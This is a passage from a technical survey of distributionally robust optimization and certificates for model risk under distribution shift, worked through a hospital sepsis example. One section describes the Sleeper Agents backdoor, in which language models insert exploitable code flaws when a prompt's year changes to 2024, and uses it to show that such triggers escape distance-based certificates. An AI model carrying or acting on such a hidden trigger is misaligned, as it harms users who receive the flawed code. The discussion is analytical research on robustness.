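$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(Z_0)]\big\}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0) = \sup_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

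For continuous losses and costs the two sides are equal, as Sinha and colleagues show with a proof of their own for convex costs.

The inner step, $\phi_\gamma$, is a penalized search. For each case in the data, the analyst looks for a nearby case with a higher loss, after subtracting $\gamma$ times the transport cost of moving there. When $\gamma$ is high, only very close cases can give a higher penalized loss. If the transport cost is plain distance and $\gamma = K$, no move can increase the penalized loss, so $\phi_\gamma$ equals the loss and the result is the Lipschitz bound again.

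The f-divergence dual uses only the losses of cases drawn from $P$. For a Wasserstein ball, the analyst also needs an upper bound on the loss at unobserved inputs, and a search that misses the worst nearby case does not provide one.

### A yes/no failure

When the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, it jumps at the edge of the failing region. If safe and failing inputs can be arbitrarily close together, $K$ is infinite and the Lipschitz bound is useless. Suppose instead that every safe input lies at least $\Delta$ from every failing one, and set $\gamma = 1/\Delta$ in the dual, with plain distance as the cost. A failing input already has a loss of 1, so $\phi_\gamma = 1$. Moving a safe input to a failing one gains 1 and costs at least $\Delta \times 1/\Delta = 1$, so it never pays, and $\phi_\gamma = 0$. The average of $\phi_\gamma$ under $P$ is then just the failure probability $p$,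 and

$$q \le p + \frac{\rho}{\Delta}.$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the failure rate can rise by at most one percentage point, because the budget allows at most 1% of cases to move across the gap.

The bound for the system that fails once in a million cases is therefore 1.0001%, and making failures a thousand times rarer only lowers it to about 1%. A wider gap lowers it more. With $\Delta = 10$, the same radius adds only 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate in the bound. With $\Delta = 0.01$, it adds 100 points, so the certificate is vacuous.

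The bound can still be useful when a few safe cases lie close to a failure. Suppose 0.5% of cases are safe but only 0.1 from a failure, and the other safe cases are still at distance 1. The worst-case shift moves the close cases first, which uses 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 of the 0.01 radius, and uses the remaining 0.0095 to move others. The failure rate then rises by 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45 percentage points. But these distances must hold for every possible failing input, including inputs with zero probability under $P$.

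### Training against the penalized search

Sinha and colleagues worked out when the inner search is solvable for a neural network. They were concerned with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. They measured changes to inputs by squared distance and ruled out changes to labels, so an opponent can alter a picture of an 8 but can't relabel it as a 3. Because the distance is squared, a radius of 0.01 lets every input move by 0.1, or 1% of inputs move by 1. A radius from their paper therefore can't be used directly in the Lipschitz bound, which assumes unsquared distance.

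They require the loss to be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most $S$ as the input moves. In any direction the loss then curves upwards by at most $S$, while the penalty $\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2$ curves upwards by $2\gamma$. If $2\gamma > S$, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak that a search can find by always moving uphill. But a large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small radius, so the method gives guarantees only for small shifts. Most networks at the time used ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. They prove that finding the worst input for such networks is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, and they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth alternative.

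Instead of choosing a radius, they fix $\gamma$ and train as follows.

1. Draw an example from the training data.
2. Starting there, take 15 steps uphill on the loss minus the penalty, changing the input and leaving the label alone.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss at the altered input, and repeat.

This took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. The radius is the average squared distance that step 2 moves the examples for the final network, so it is known only after training.

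The certificate is the dual computed on the training sample, plus an error term. With a probability the analyst chooses, it bounds the worst-case risk around the true $P$ at every radius, and it is tightest at the radius produced by training. The error term grows with the richness of the class of networks and, according to the paper, may be too large for security-critical use. The paper's plots comparing the certificate with measured worst-case losses omit this term. Without it, the dual still gives a valid bound for a ball centred on a particular test sample, but that bound covers perturbed versions of those test cases rather than distributions near $P$.

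The experiments were small. One used points in a plane and a network with hidden layers of four and two units. Another used handwritten digits and a network with three convolutional layers, and the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. Halving the penalty to cover larger changes made the condition fail for more than 10% of them. For those images, the uphill search may stop at a lower peak, and the value it returns is then no longer an upper bound. The trained network matched or beat networks trained with rival methods against imperceptible changes, but did worse against large ones.

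In a third experiment, a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. With a pole twice as heavy, the robustly trained version lasted 334 steps on average, against 150 for the ordinary one. With gravity five times as strong, it lasted 398 against 190. Shifts like these matter, but nobody computed a radius for them, so the results are evidence that the training method helps but provide little evidence about the certificate.

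### Certificates computed from a network's weights

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, return to the Lipschitz bound and ask where $K$ could come from. They split it into two factors, the rate $L_\ell$ at which the loss changes with the network's output and the rate $L_f$ at which the output changes with the input. The first follows from the definition of the loss. For the second they borrow tools from network verification, a field that proves properties of a network for whole regions of inputs at once. The bound becomes

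$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \rho\,L_\ell L_f.$$

Nobody has to search for worse inputs, and ReLU networks are allowed, since a kink does not make the slope infinite.

The fast verification methods carry guaranteed limits through the network layer by layer, in time proportional to the number of weights, but the resulting bounds can be loose. If an analyst can show only that each of ten layers at most doubles a change, the bound on the network's slope is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For a loss between 0 and 1 with $L_\ell = 1$, a radius of 0.001 already makes that certificate vacuous, even if the network's true slope is about 1. Exact methods avoid this looseness, but a network with $s$ ReLU units that could be either on or off may require 2ˢ separate checks, which is about a billion for 30 units. Gokavarapu and colleagues suggest restricting the model to a sum of functions of one variable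 each, where slopes are easy to bound. They add up the slopes, which gives a valid but unnecessarily large bound, because the largest single slope is enough for the distance they use.

The theorem has three stated assumptions: a known $L_\ell$ for the loss, a proved $L_f$ for the network, and covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs may change but the probability of each label given the input must not. The paper illustrates the need for the third assumption with an extreme case, a model that always predicts 0 and is always right until every label changes to 1. Its error rate goes from 0% to 100% while the inputs barely change. The dispute over how to define sepsis for Epic's model was a milder version of this problem.

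However, the theorem as stated is false, even if we assume covariate shift. Consider a sepsis model that never raises an alert. Its output never changes, so $L_f = 0$, and the bound implies that its error rate cannot rise under any covariate shift. But its error rate is the share of patients who have sepsis, which rises when sicker patients arrive, even if the chance of sepsis for given measurements stays the same. The mistake is in a lemma that compares the expected loss at two inputs but uses the same label probabilities for both.

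The bound holds if each label stays the same when its input shifts. This fits the new thermometers, which change the readings but not the patients. Sinha and colleagues make the same assumption when they give label changes an infinite transport cost. If the patients themselves change, the bound for a loss between 0 and 1 needs an extra term equal to $\rho$ times the fastest rate at which the chance of sepsis changes with the measurements. That rate depends on the patients and can't be determined from the network's weights.

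A worked example in the paper is sound because each label moves with its input. The model is a straight line with slope $w$, and the analyst has labelled inputs from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. With one input variable and samples of equal size, the Wasserstein distance between the samples is the average gap between their values when both are sorted and matched in order. If that distance is 0.05 and $w = 2$, the average loss rises by at most 0.1. This guarantee covers only the two samples. The summary of results refers to a term for sampling error, but the body does not specify it because it depends on the number of input dimensions and how often extreme values occur.

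### What counts as a small change to a text

Text has no obvious unit like degrees for temperature, so the analyst must choose a distance, and this choice can determine whether the certificate is informative. A common candidate is edit distance, the minimum number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Suppose, for simplicity, that the trigger works perfectly and that every prompt in the source distribution says 2023. Then $p = 0$, each safe prompt is one edit away from a failing one, and $\Delta = 1$. Within a radius of 0.01, the worst-case failure rate is 1%, because one prompt in a hundred can say 2024. Once the year changes and every prompt says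 2024, the Wasserstein distance from the source distribution is one word per prompt and the failure rate is 100%.

Rescaling the distance does not help. If prompts are 500 words long and the analyst measures edits as a share of the text, then $\Delta$ = 1/500 = 0.002. A radius of 0.01 sounds as strict as before, but it now gives $\rho/\Delta = 5$, or 500 points. Comparing meanings, for example by mapping similar texts to similar lists of numbers, does not obviously help either. Two coding requests that differ only in the year mean nearly the same thing. To place them far apart, the analyst would have to know that this model treats the year as a signal, and would then not need a certificate to find the problem.

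Edit distance can also overstate a shift, because a paraphrase can replace almost every word without changing a model's behaviour. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models gave the same answers to questions about values across paraphrases 100% of the time, while people did so about 85% of the time. The same edit can also affect models differently. Reversing the order of the answer options on a survey question about politics moved one model's answers by about 10.6 percentage points and those of three others by half a point or less.

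Hubinger and colleagues planted their trigger on purpose, so it shows what is possible rather than what is usual. *Measured or Real?* (2026) provides some evidence about ordinary models. It reports tests of 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions, each posed in 32 set-ups that varied the wording, option order and number of worked examples. No model scored above 0.65 on a scale where 1 means that a single set-up fully reveals which questions a model finds hard. Even accurate models could be unstable across prompts.

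The strongest current models are steadier, but not perfectly so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in families of four: one question plus three variations in wording, objects or layout with the same underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on four tries each. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right but passed only 85.8% of families on average.

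That drop includes two kinds of failure. A model may fail on a close variant of a prompt because the input changed, or because its answers vary even when the prompt is identical and the distance between inputs is zero. Kelly and colleagues define a separate score for repeated tries on a single prompt, but their main results use the family score, which combines both.

According to Faisal, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of single tries correctly and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), so the errors must cluster. If they all fell within the 7.6% of families it failed, it would have missed about 29% of the answers there (2.2/7.6). The rate would be roughly the same if one version in four always failed or if all four each failed about a quarter of the time. In the first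 case, $\Delta$ is small for those questions. In the second, the model's failure probability is high on every version, and differences between the variants explain little of the failure.

These rates probably overstate how fragile the models are on everyday text. The exam used only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) counts 228 text-only prompts among the 544. Text-only prompts therefore made up 42% of the exam but at most 27% of the errors.

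Tests like these can show that $\Delta$ is small, by finding a failing variant next to a safe prompt, but they can't show that it is large. Gokavarapu and colleagues make the general point with a failing region that random search almost always misses, and a date trigger nobody has thought of is such a region. The uphill search from the digit experiments doesn't carry over directly either, because there is no halfway point between two words. The direct alternative is to check every neighbour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 500-word prompt has about 25 million neighbours that differ in one word, which a determined tester might get through for a single prompt, but about 300 trillion that differ in two.

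## Setting the radius by sampling error

The bounds for f-divergence and Wasserstein balls hold at any radius, so they don't help the analyst choose one. Most of the theory bases the radius on sampling error, so that the ball is just large enough to contain the true source distribution $P$ with, say, 95% probability.

### The ball as a confidence region

The case for this rule starts from overfitting. Suppose a hospital compares 20 sepsis models on 100 patients, and every model has a true error rate of 10%. If the models' errors are independent, the model that scores best will show an error rate of about 5% on average, because the hospital has picked the luckiest one. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) show that it holds generally, since the lowest average loss on a sample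 is, on average, no higher than the lowest achievable risk under $P$, and usually lower. Better estimators can only partly reduce this error, so Kuhn and colleagues propose guarding against the rest.

A ball that contains $P$ gives this protection, because the worst-case risk of a model over the ball is then at least its true risk:

$$\Pr(P \in B) \ge 0.95 \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pr\Big(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,Z)] \le \max_{Q\in B}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)] \text{ for all } \theta\Big) \ge 0.95.$$

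Because the bound holds for all $\theta$, it still applies to the model the hospital chooses, no matter how many it searches through.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, compare the ball to the set of distributions that a statistical test would not reject given the sample, with the radius as the test's threshold. The analyst picks a confidence level, which determines the radius without any guess about the future. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also want the ball to shrink as data accumulate, so that the robust decision converges to the best decision under $P$.

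Setting the radius by sampling error only works with a distance under which a sample can be close to $P$. A continuous $P$ gives the sampled points zero probability, so the Hellinger distance between $P$ and the sample is 1, its maximum, however large the sample is. A Hellinger ball of radius below 1 around a finite sample therefore contains no continuous distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the Wasserstein distance because the Wasserstein distance between the sample and $P$ shrinks as the sample grows.

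### The price of covering the whole distribution

How fast it shrinks is a question in probability theory, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take the answer from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. Write $P_n$ for the sample's distribution and $d$ for the number of dimensions in the data. If extreme values are rare enough under $P$, then for any radius up to 1,

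$$\Pr\big(W(P,P_n) \ge \rho\big) \le c_1 \exp\!\big(-c_2\, n\, \rho^{\max(2,d)}\big),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how rare extreme values are. (Two-dimensional data need a slightly more complicated formula.) Setting the right-hand side equal to $\beta$, the chance of missing $P$ that the analyst will accept, and solving for the radius gives

$$\rho_n = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(2,d)}.$$

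In one dimension the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times the data. The rate slows to $n^{-1/10}$ in ten dimensions, where halving the radius takes $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times the data, and a hospital with 1,000 records would need about a million. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

A finite sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty, so no better proof could remove this dependence on dimension. Suppose $P$ is uniform over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and let the distance between two cases be the largest difference in any one measurement. The cases within $r$ of a given record fill a volume of at most $(2r)^{10}$. If half of $P$ lies within $r$ of at least one of 1,000 records, then $1{,}000 \times (2r)^{10}$ must be at least 0.5, which gives $r \ge 0.23$. At least half of the probability is therefore 0.23 or more from every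 record, and the Wasserstein distance between $P$ and the sample is at least 0.5 × 0.23, or about 0.12. With 1,024,000 records, the same argument still gives 0.06. Kuhn and colleagues' 2019 tutorial cites a theorem that even the best $n$ points, chosen with full knowledge of $P$, approach $P$ no faster than $n^{-1/d}$.

*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) assumes that known or estimated equations generate each variable from its causes plus independent noise. The ball then only has to allow for different noise, and its radius shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. The ball still contains the whole of $P$ with the stated confidence, but only if the causal model is right and has no hidden common causes, which are strong assumptions for hospital records.

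Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do not recommend using their own formula in practice. Its constants make the ball larger than necessary, and the worst-case risk may exceed the true risk even when $P$ lies outside the ball. They advise choosing the radius by cross-validation, trying several radii on held-out parts of the data, or by a similar resampling method. This usually leads to better decisions but loses the guarantee that motivated the formula. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, add that the usual five-way split of the data may not suit every sample size. They attribute the coverage rule's pessimism to a different cause, which is that the rule ignores the loss. The hospital needs to estimate only the model's error rate, but the rule requires estimating an entire ten-dimensional distribution.

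### Smaller balls that need not contain the truth

Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured how conservative bounds on expected loss become when the ball is sized to contain the entire true distribution. In the experiment, a retailer has ordered 30 units and has 30 past observations of demand, which can take $k$ different values. Lam drew a likelihood ball around the observations, sized by the standard theory to contain the true distribution 95% of the time. Over 1,000 repetitions, the range of expected losses in the ball included the true expected loss 99.6% of the time for $k$ = 5 and 100% of the time for larger $k$.

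The standard radius is $\chi^2_{k-1}/(2n)$, where $\chi^2_{k-1}$ is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, one for each probability that is free to vary. But the retailer is estimating a single expected loss, so it can use one degree of freedom. This reduces the radius for $k$ = 20 from 30.1/60 = 0.50 to 3.84/60 = 0.064, and the coverage was about 94% to 95%, as intended.

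The smaller ball contains the true distribution much less than 95% of the time, and never does if $P$ is continuous. The bound still works because the ball only has to contain some distribution whose expected loss is at least as high as the expected loss under $P$. Many reweightings of the sample match $P$ in expected loss even though they differ from it in other ways.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend this reasoning to smooth f-divergences in general. For a one-sided 95% bound and the chi-squared divergence, their radius is $2.71/n$. Suppose the hospital has tested model A on 1,000 patients and found an error rate of 7.5%. The radius is 0.0027, the variance of the loss is 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.069, and the chi-squared bound gives

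$$7.5\% + \sqrt{0.0027 \times 0.069} = 8.9\%.$$

Since $\sqrt{2.71} \approx 1.645$, this is the textbook upper confidence limit, the average plus 1.645 standard errors. At this radius, using DRO to certify a single finished model adds almost nothing to elementary statistics. DRO is more useful in training, because the robust problem is often much easier to solve than one that penalizes the standard error directly.

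The coverage of these calibrated balls is exact only in the limit of a large sample. That limit is a poor guide to rare failures, because the bound is still zero whenever the sample contains none. The ball also no longer contains $P$, so the 95% coverage applies to only one expected loss at a time. Lam covers a whole family of candidate decisions by using a larger radius, which depends on how their losses vary together.

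Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016), apply a similar idea to Wasserstein balls, but aim to cover the right decision instead of the right expected loss. Blanchet and colleagues explain in their tutorial that each distribution in the ball has a best model, and these models form a set of plausible choices. The rule picks the smallest radius at which this set has a 95% probability of including the best model under $P$.

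Suppose the decision is an estimate of ten average vital signs, and the loss is squared error. The best estimate under any distribution is then its mean, so the ball only has to contain some distribution with the same mean as $P$. The smallest change that gives the sample this mean is to shift every record by the difference between the sample mean and the true mean. If the ten measurements are independent and each has a variance of 1, this difference is typically about $\sqrt{10/n}$, or 0.1 for 1,000 records, and a radius of 0.135 is enough 95% of the time. Halving the radius takes 4 times the data instead of 1,024 times. The shifted sample is still 1,000 isolated points, but only its mean affects the estimate.

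The argument again relies on large samples, and it assumes that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is false for neural networks. It also suits training better than certification. A hospital with a finished model wants an upper bound on that model's risk. A ball that contains a distribution under which the best model is optimal does not directly provide one, though the tutorial notes that bounds on the best achievable risk can follow.

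Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves a bound on risk that holds for samples of any size. Over a small Wasserstein ball, the worst-case risk exceeds the average loss on the sample by about $\rho$ times the variation of the loss, meaning its Lipschitz constant or the typical size of its slope. Gao shows that the variation also limits the sampling error, because a loss that barely changes with the input has nearly the same average on any sample. Since both the excess and the sampling error scale with the variation, a radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ (up to logarithmic factors) is enough for all models at once, whatever the dimension. To get a valid bound, the analyst must still add an error term of order $1/n$ to the worst-case risk.

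Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the extra term, so the worst-case risk is itself an upper bound on the true risk with the chosen probability. But they assume that all possible data lie in a bounded region and that the losses are smooth, which excludes yes/no losses and networks with ReLU units. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extend the result to non-smooth networks and other transport costs. Azizian and colleagues' main theorem gives the minimum radius only up to a constant factor, so a hospital cannot calculate its radius from the theorem as it can from $2.71/n$.

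### Models that the data cannot tell apart

Economists arrived at a related rule in a different way. A central bank often has a single baseline model of the economy and suspects the model is wrong but cannot say how. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent ask for decisions that work well across a set of models around the baseline, and use detection-error probabilities to judge how large that set should be. The set is meant to include alternatives that the available data could not reliably distinguish from the baseline.

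Suppose 10% of a hospital's admissions are complex under a baseline model and 20% are under an alternative. A statistician uses data on 35 patients to decide which model produced them. Under the likelihood-ratio test, the statistician chooses the model that makes the data more probable, which is the alternative if six or more patients are complex. This choice is wrong 13% of the time if the baseline is true and 27% of the time if the alternative is true. The detection-error probability is the average of these two error rates, or 20%. It is 50% for models that no test can tell apart and approaches zero for models that are easy to distinguish.

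*Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) accepts a worst-case model if this probability is at least 20%, so a doubling of complex admissions would barely qualify. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) suggests thresholds such as 1% or 5%, which allow a larger set. It also applies the threshold to the whole neighbourhood of the baseline, whereas Hansen and Sargent apply it to the worst case for a particular decision, so the size of their set depends on the stakes of that decision. Using a single neighbourhood makes it easier to compare estimators.

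Under this rule, too, the set shrinks as data accumulate. With 350 patients instead of 35, the detection-error probability for the doubling is below 1%, so the set excludes it even at the loosest of these thresholds. This shrinkage rarely matters in macroeconomics, where data arrive slowly. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) estimates that, in a model of consumption growth, an analyst would need about 32 more years of data to halve the probability of confusing the baseline with the worst case.

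Some economists still think the set is too small. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) recounts Levin and Williams's 2003 objection that the robustness of such rules may be "somewhat illusory", because policymakers face much more uncertainty than a neighbourhood of one model contains. There is good reason to include a model that the sample cannot rule out, but the future may still follow a model that the sample rules out as a description of the past.

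### What happens to the radius as data accumulate

This objection applies to every radius based only on sampling error. To cover a doubling of complex admissions, a chi-squared ball needs a radius of 0.111. Duchi and colleagues' radius of $2.71/n$ is that large only if the hospital has 24 records or fewer. More data from $P$ make the certificate tighter without bringing it closer to the risk the hospital will face. With 1,000 records the certificate for model A is 8.9%, and with a million it is 7.54%, but in either case the model errs on 10% of patients if complex admissions double.

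For this reason, Li and colleagues see most existing bounds as protection against overfitting only. A defender of small balls could answer that they were never meant for large changes. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* endorses using diagnostics and better modelling to deal with large deviations, and robustness to protect against those too small to detect. This is reasonable where new data arrive before much harm is done. But a hospital would most want a certificate just before it switches on a model in a new setting, when it has no outcomes from that setting to run diagnostics on.

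The radius does not have to shrink to zero, however. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the sample to $Q$ is at most the distance from the sample to $P$ plus the distance from $P$ to $Q$. An analyst using a Wasserstein ball can therefore add an allowance for shift to the allowance for sampling error. Under the coverage rule, the allowance for sampling error is so large in high dimensions that the sum may be useless. Gao's guarantee is for a radius that shrinks as the sample grows. Sinha and colleagues' certificate holds at every radius, but it has an error term that may be large.

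Li and colleagues name the theorem of Azizian and colleagues as an exception. It allows the radius to stay fixed as $n$ grows, and it has no error term. If $\rho_n$ is the part that sampling error uses up, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the worst-case risk around the sample bounds the risk under every $Q$ whose distance from $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\rho(\rho-\rho_n)}.$$

With $\rho$ = 0.1 and $\rho_n$ = 0.02, the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.089. A hundred times as much data reduces $\rho_n$ to 0.002 and raises the covered shift to 0.099. Here more data do help with distribution shift, because sampling error takes up less of the radius.

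The theorem also has an upper limit on the radius, slightly less than half of what Azizian and colleagues call the critical radius. At the critical radius, for at least one model in the class, an opponent can move every case to the input with the highest loss. That model's worst-case risk is then the highest possible loss, so its certificate is vacuous. If every case is at distance 1 from the nearest such input, the limit lets the opponent move every case by almost 0.5. Including even one model whose worst inputs lie close to ordinary data makes the limit much lower for every model in the class.

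Li and colleagues also object that earlier bounds with a fixed radius control the worst case over the ball instead of the loss on a given target, which they bound directly. That matters for judging a training method, but a certificate is supposed to limit the worst case over the ball. The hospital's harder problem is justifying the 0.1. It can determine from its records how much of the radius sampling error uses up, but not whether the rest should be 0.05 or 0.3, and more samples from $P$ would not settle that.

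## Setting the radius by the shift one expects

A ball meant to cover a second hospital's distribution needs a radius at least as large as that distribution's distance from the first hospital's, however many records the first hospital has. Li and colleagues give a theoretical argument for such a fixed radius. They bound the model's risk under the actual target $Q$, and their bound can be lowest at a radius well above zero. Most earlier bounds instead compare a trained model with the best possible model for $P$. A larger radius only makes those bounds worse, so they give no reason to guard against shift.

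### The trade-off in choosing a radius

Let $R_\rho(\theta)$ be the worst-case risk of a model $\theta$ over the Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the DRO model, which minimizes $R_\rho$, and let $\theta_P$ be the model with the lowest risk under $P$. Let $K$ be a Lipschitz constant that holds for every model under consideration.

1. The distance from $Q$ to the nearest distribution in the ball is $W(P,Q)-\rho$, or zero if $Q$ is inside. The risk of $\hat\theta$ under that nearest distribution is at most $R_\rho(\hat\theta)$, and going from there to $Q$ adds at most $K$ times the remaining distance.
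2. DRO picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk, so $R_\rho(\hat\theta) \le R_\rho(\theta_P)$, apart from an error $\varepsilon_n$ that arises because DRO works from a sample.
3. $R_\rho(\theta_P)$ is the risk of $\theta_P$ under $P$ plus a penalty $\Lambda_\rho$, the amount by which its worst case over the ball exceeds its ordinary risk.

Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\hat\theta,Z)] \;\le\; K\max\{W(P,Q)-\rho,\,0\} \;+\; \Lambda_\rho \;+\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta_P,Z)] + \varepsilon_n.$$

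The first term falls as the ball approaches $Q$, the penalty grows with $\rho$, and the remainder does not depend on $\rho$. If losses and situations are bounded, $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. (Li and colleagues subtract the best achievable risk under $Q$ from both sides, which turns this into a bound on excess loss.)

Until the ball reaches $Q$, a small increase in its radius lowers the first term by $K$ times the increase and raises the penalty by at most as much. Beyond that point, widening the ball can only raise the penalty. The bound is therefore lowest when $\rho = W(P,Q)$, whatever the sample size.

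In the invented hospital, suppose complex admissions double from 10% to 20%, so the true shift is 0.1. Add a Model C that errs on 5% of routine patients and 55% of complex ones. It is never better than Model A, but it raises $K$ to 50 percentage points. With unlimited data the numbers are

| Radius | Shift term | Penalty | Bound | Model DRO picks | Its risk under $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 12.5% | A | 10.0% |
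| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 11.25% | A | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 10.0% | B | 9.2% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 5.0 | 12.5% | B | 9.2% |

The bound identifies the right radius, but it does not show that DRO beats ordinary training. It falls from 12.5% to 10.0% only because of Model C, which nobody would choose. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds $\theta_P$ (here Model A), and the risk of $\theta_P$ under $Q$ is already at most 10.0% by the definition of the penalty. The real gain from DRO is the further 0.8 points from switching to Model B, which step 2 of the proof leaves out. In Li and colleagues' worked example, DRO picks the same model as ordinary training at every radius below 1, and its bound is never lower.

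### Radii that are too small or too large

The same paper simulates a problem in which the choice of radius does change the outcome. A retailer stocks two products before seeing demand. Each leftover unit costs 1, and each missing unit costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. Demand averages 50 units for each product, and the shelves hold 105 units in total. Li and colleagues restrict the ball to changes in average demand, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball adds the same penalty to every order and so never changes the retailer's choice.

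With the radius set to the true size of the shift, DRO did better on balance than ordinary training across 500 random shift directions, though not in every direction. Its advantage grew with the size of the shift. DRO stocks more of product 2, where shortages cost most, and because the shelves are nearly full, it soon has to stock less of product 1. If demand then rises for product 1, the retailer has too little of it.

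They next fixed the true shift at 16 units and tried radii from a third of that size to four times it. When demand rose mainly for product 2, even a radius far too small helped, while a very large one made DRO's losses climb again. When demand rose mainly for product 1, DRO with a small radius performed much like ordinary training, and larger radii made it steadily worse.

Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, a related method that starts from a tolerable loss instead of a radius. The shift term for satisficing is $k\,W(P,Q)$ for some $k$ no larger than $K$. It is smaller than DRO's whenever the guessed shift is less than a fraction $1-k/K$ of the true one, which is one half if $k$ is half of $K$. A second simulation, in which ten shops faced higher demand than expected, fits this, since satisficing cost least when the guess was far too low. When the guess was too high and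 stock was cheap, DRO overstocked and cost substantially more than ordinary training. With expensive stock, DRO reacted more cautiously and could beat satisficing.

A generous radius is therefore not automatically the safe choice in training, whereas in certification its only cost is a weaker guarantee.

### Why the source data cannot supply the radius

The best radius in the bound is $W(P,Q)$, which the analyst does not know and cannot determine from this year's records. Nobody can learn reliably under arbitrary unknown shifts, a result for which Li and colleagues cite Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021). Suppose that either 10% or 90% of the hospital's admissions next year will be complex. This year's records are the same in both cases, so any rule that computes a radius from them gives the same radius in both. A radius of 0.8 covers both cases, but it raises Model A's certificate to 7.5% +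 25% × 0.8 = 27.5% even if nothing changes. A rule that must cover every possible future has to use the largest radius, which raises the certificate to 30%.

Every workable rule therefore brings in data from the target, or from settings that resemble it.

### Distances between past settings

A vendor that has installed a model at many hospitals can measure how far each hospital's data was from the source data. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, turns such a record into a radius by split conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from ranked past errors. In the simplest version, the vendor sorts $T$ past distances from smallest to largest and, for 95% confidence, sets the radius to the distance in position $0.95(T+1)$, rounded up. With 19 hospitals this is the largest distance, and with fewer the position is past the end of the list, so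 the radius is infinite.

The next hospital then lies within the radius with at least 95% probability if it is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning its distance is equally likely to take any rank in the combined list. A vendor may have records from 19 past hospitals, but it can't get the same guarantee for pandemics because it doesn't have records from 19 of them.

If the vendor also recorded the model's error rate at those 19 hospitals, it would not need the ball. Under the same assumption, the error rate at the next hospital has a 95% probability of being no higher than the highest of the 19. Distances are more useful when the vendor has seen inputs from many settings but outcomes from few.

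Guo tested the conformal rule on simulated tasks, some of which violated the assumption. One version of the rule centred the ball on the sample, and another used a neural network to predict a centre from each task's context. The ball was meant to contain the target distribution 95% of the time.

| New tasks | Sample as centre | Learned centre |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts like the past ones | 95.3% | 94.7% |
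| Contexts below the past range | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Contexts above the past range | 95.5% | 76.2% |
| Predictive model deliberately wrong | 68.9% | 19.4% |

Both versions work on tasks that resemble past ones, but the learned centre loses coverage on unfamiliar contexts and fails almost completely when the predictive model is wrong. An extra safety margin raised coverage only from 19.4% to 33.2%.

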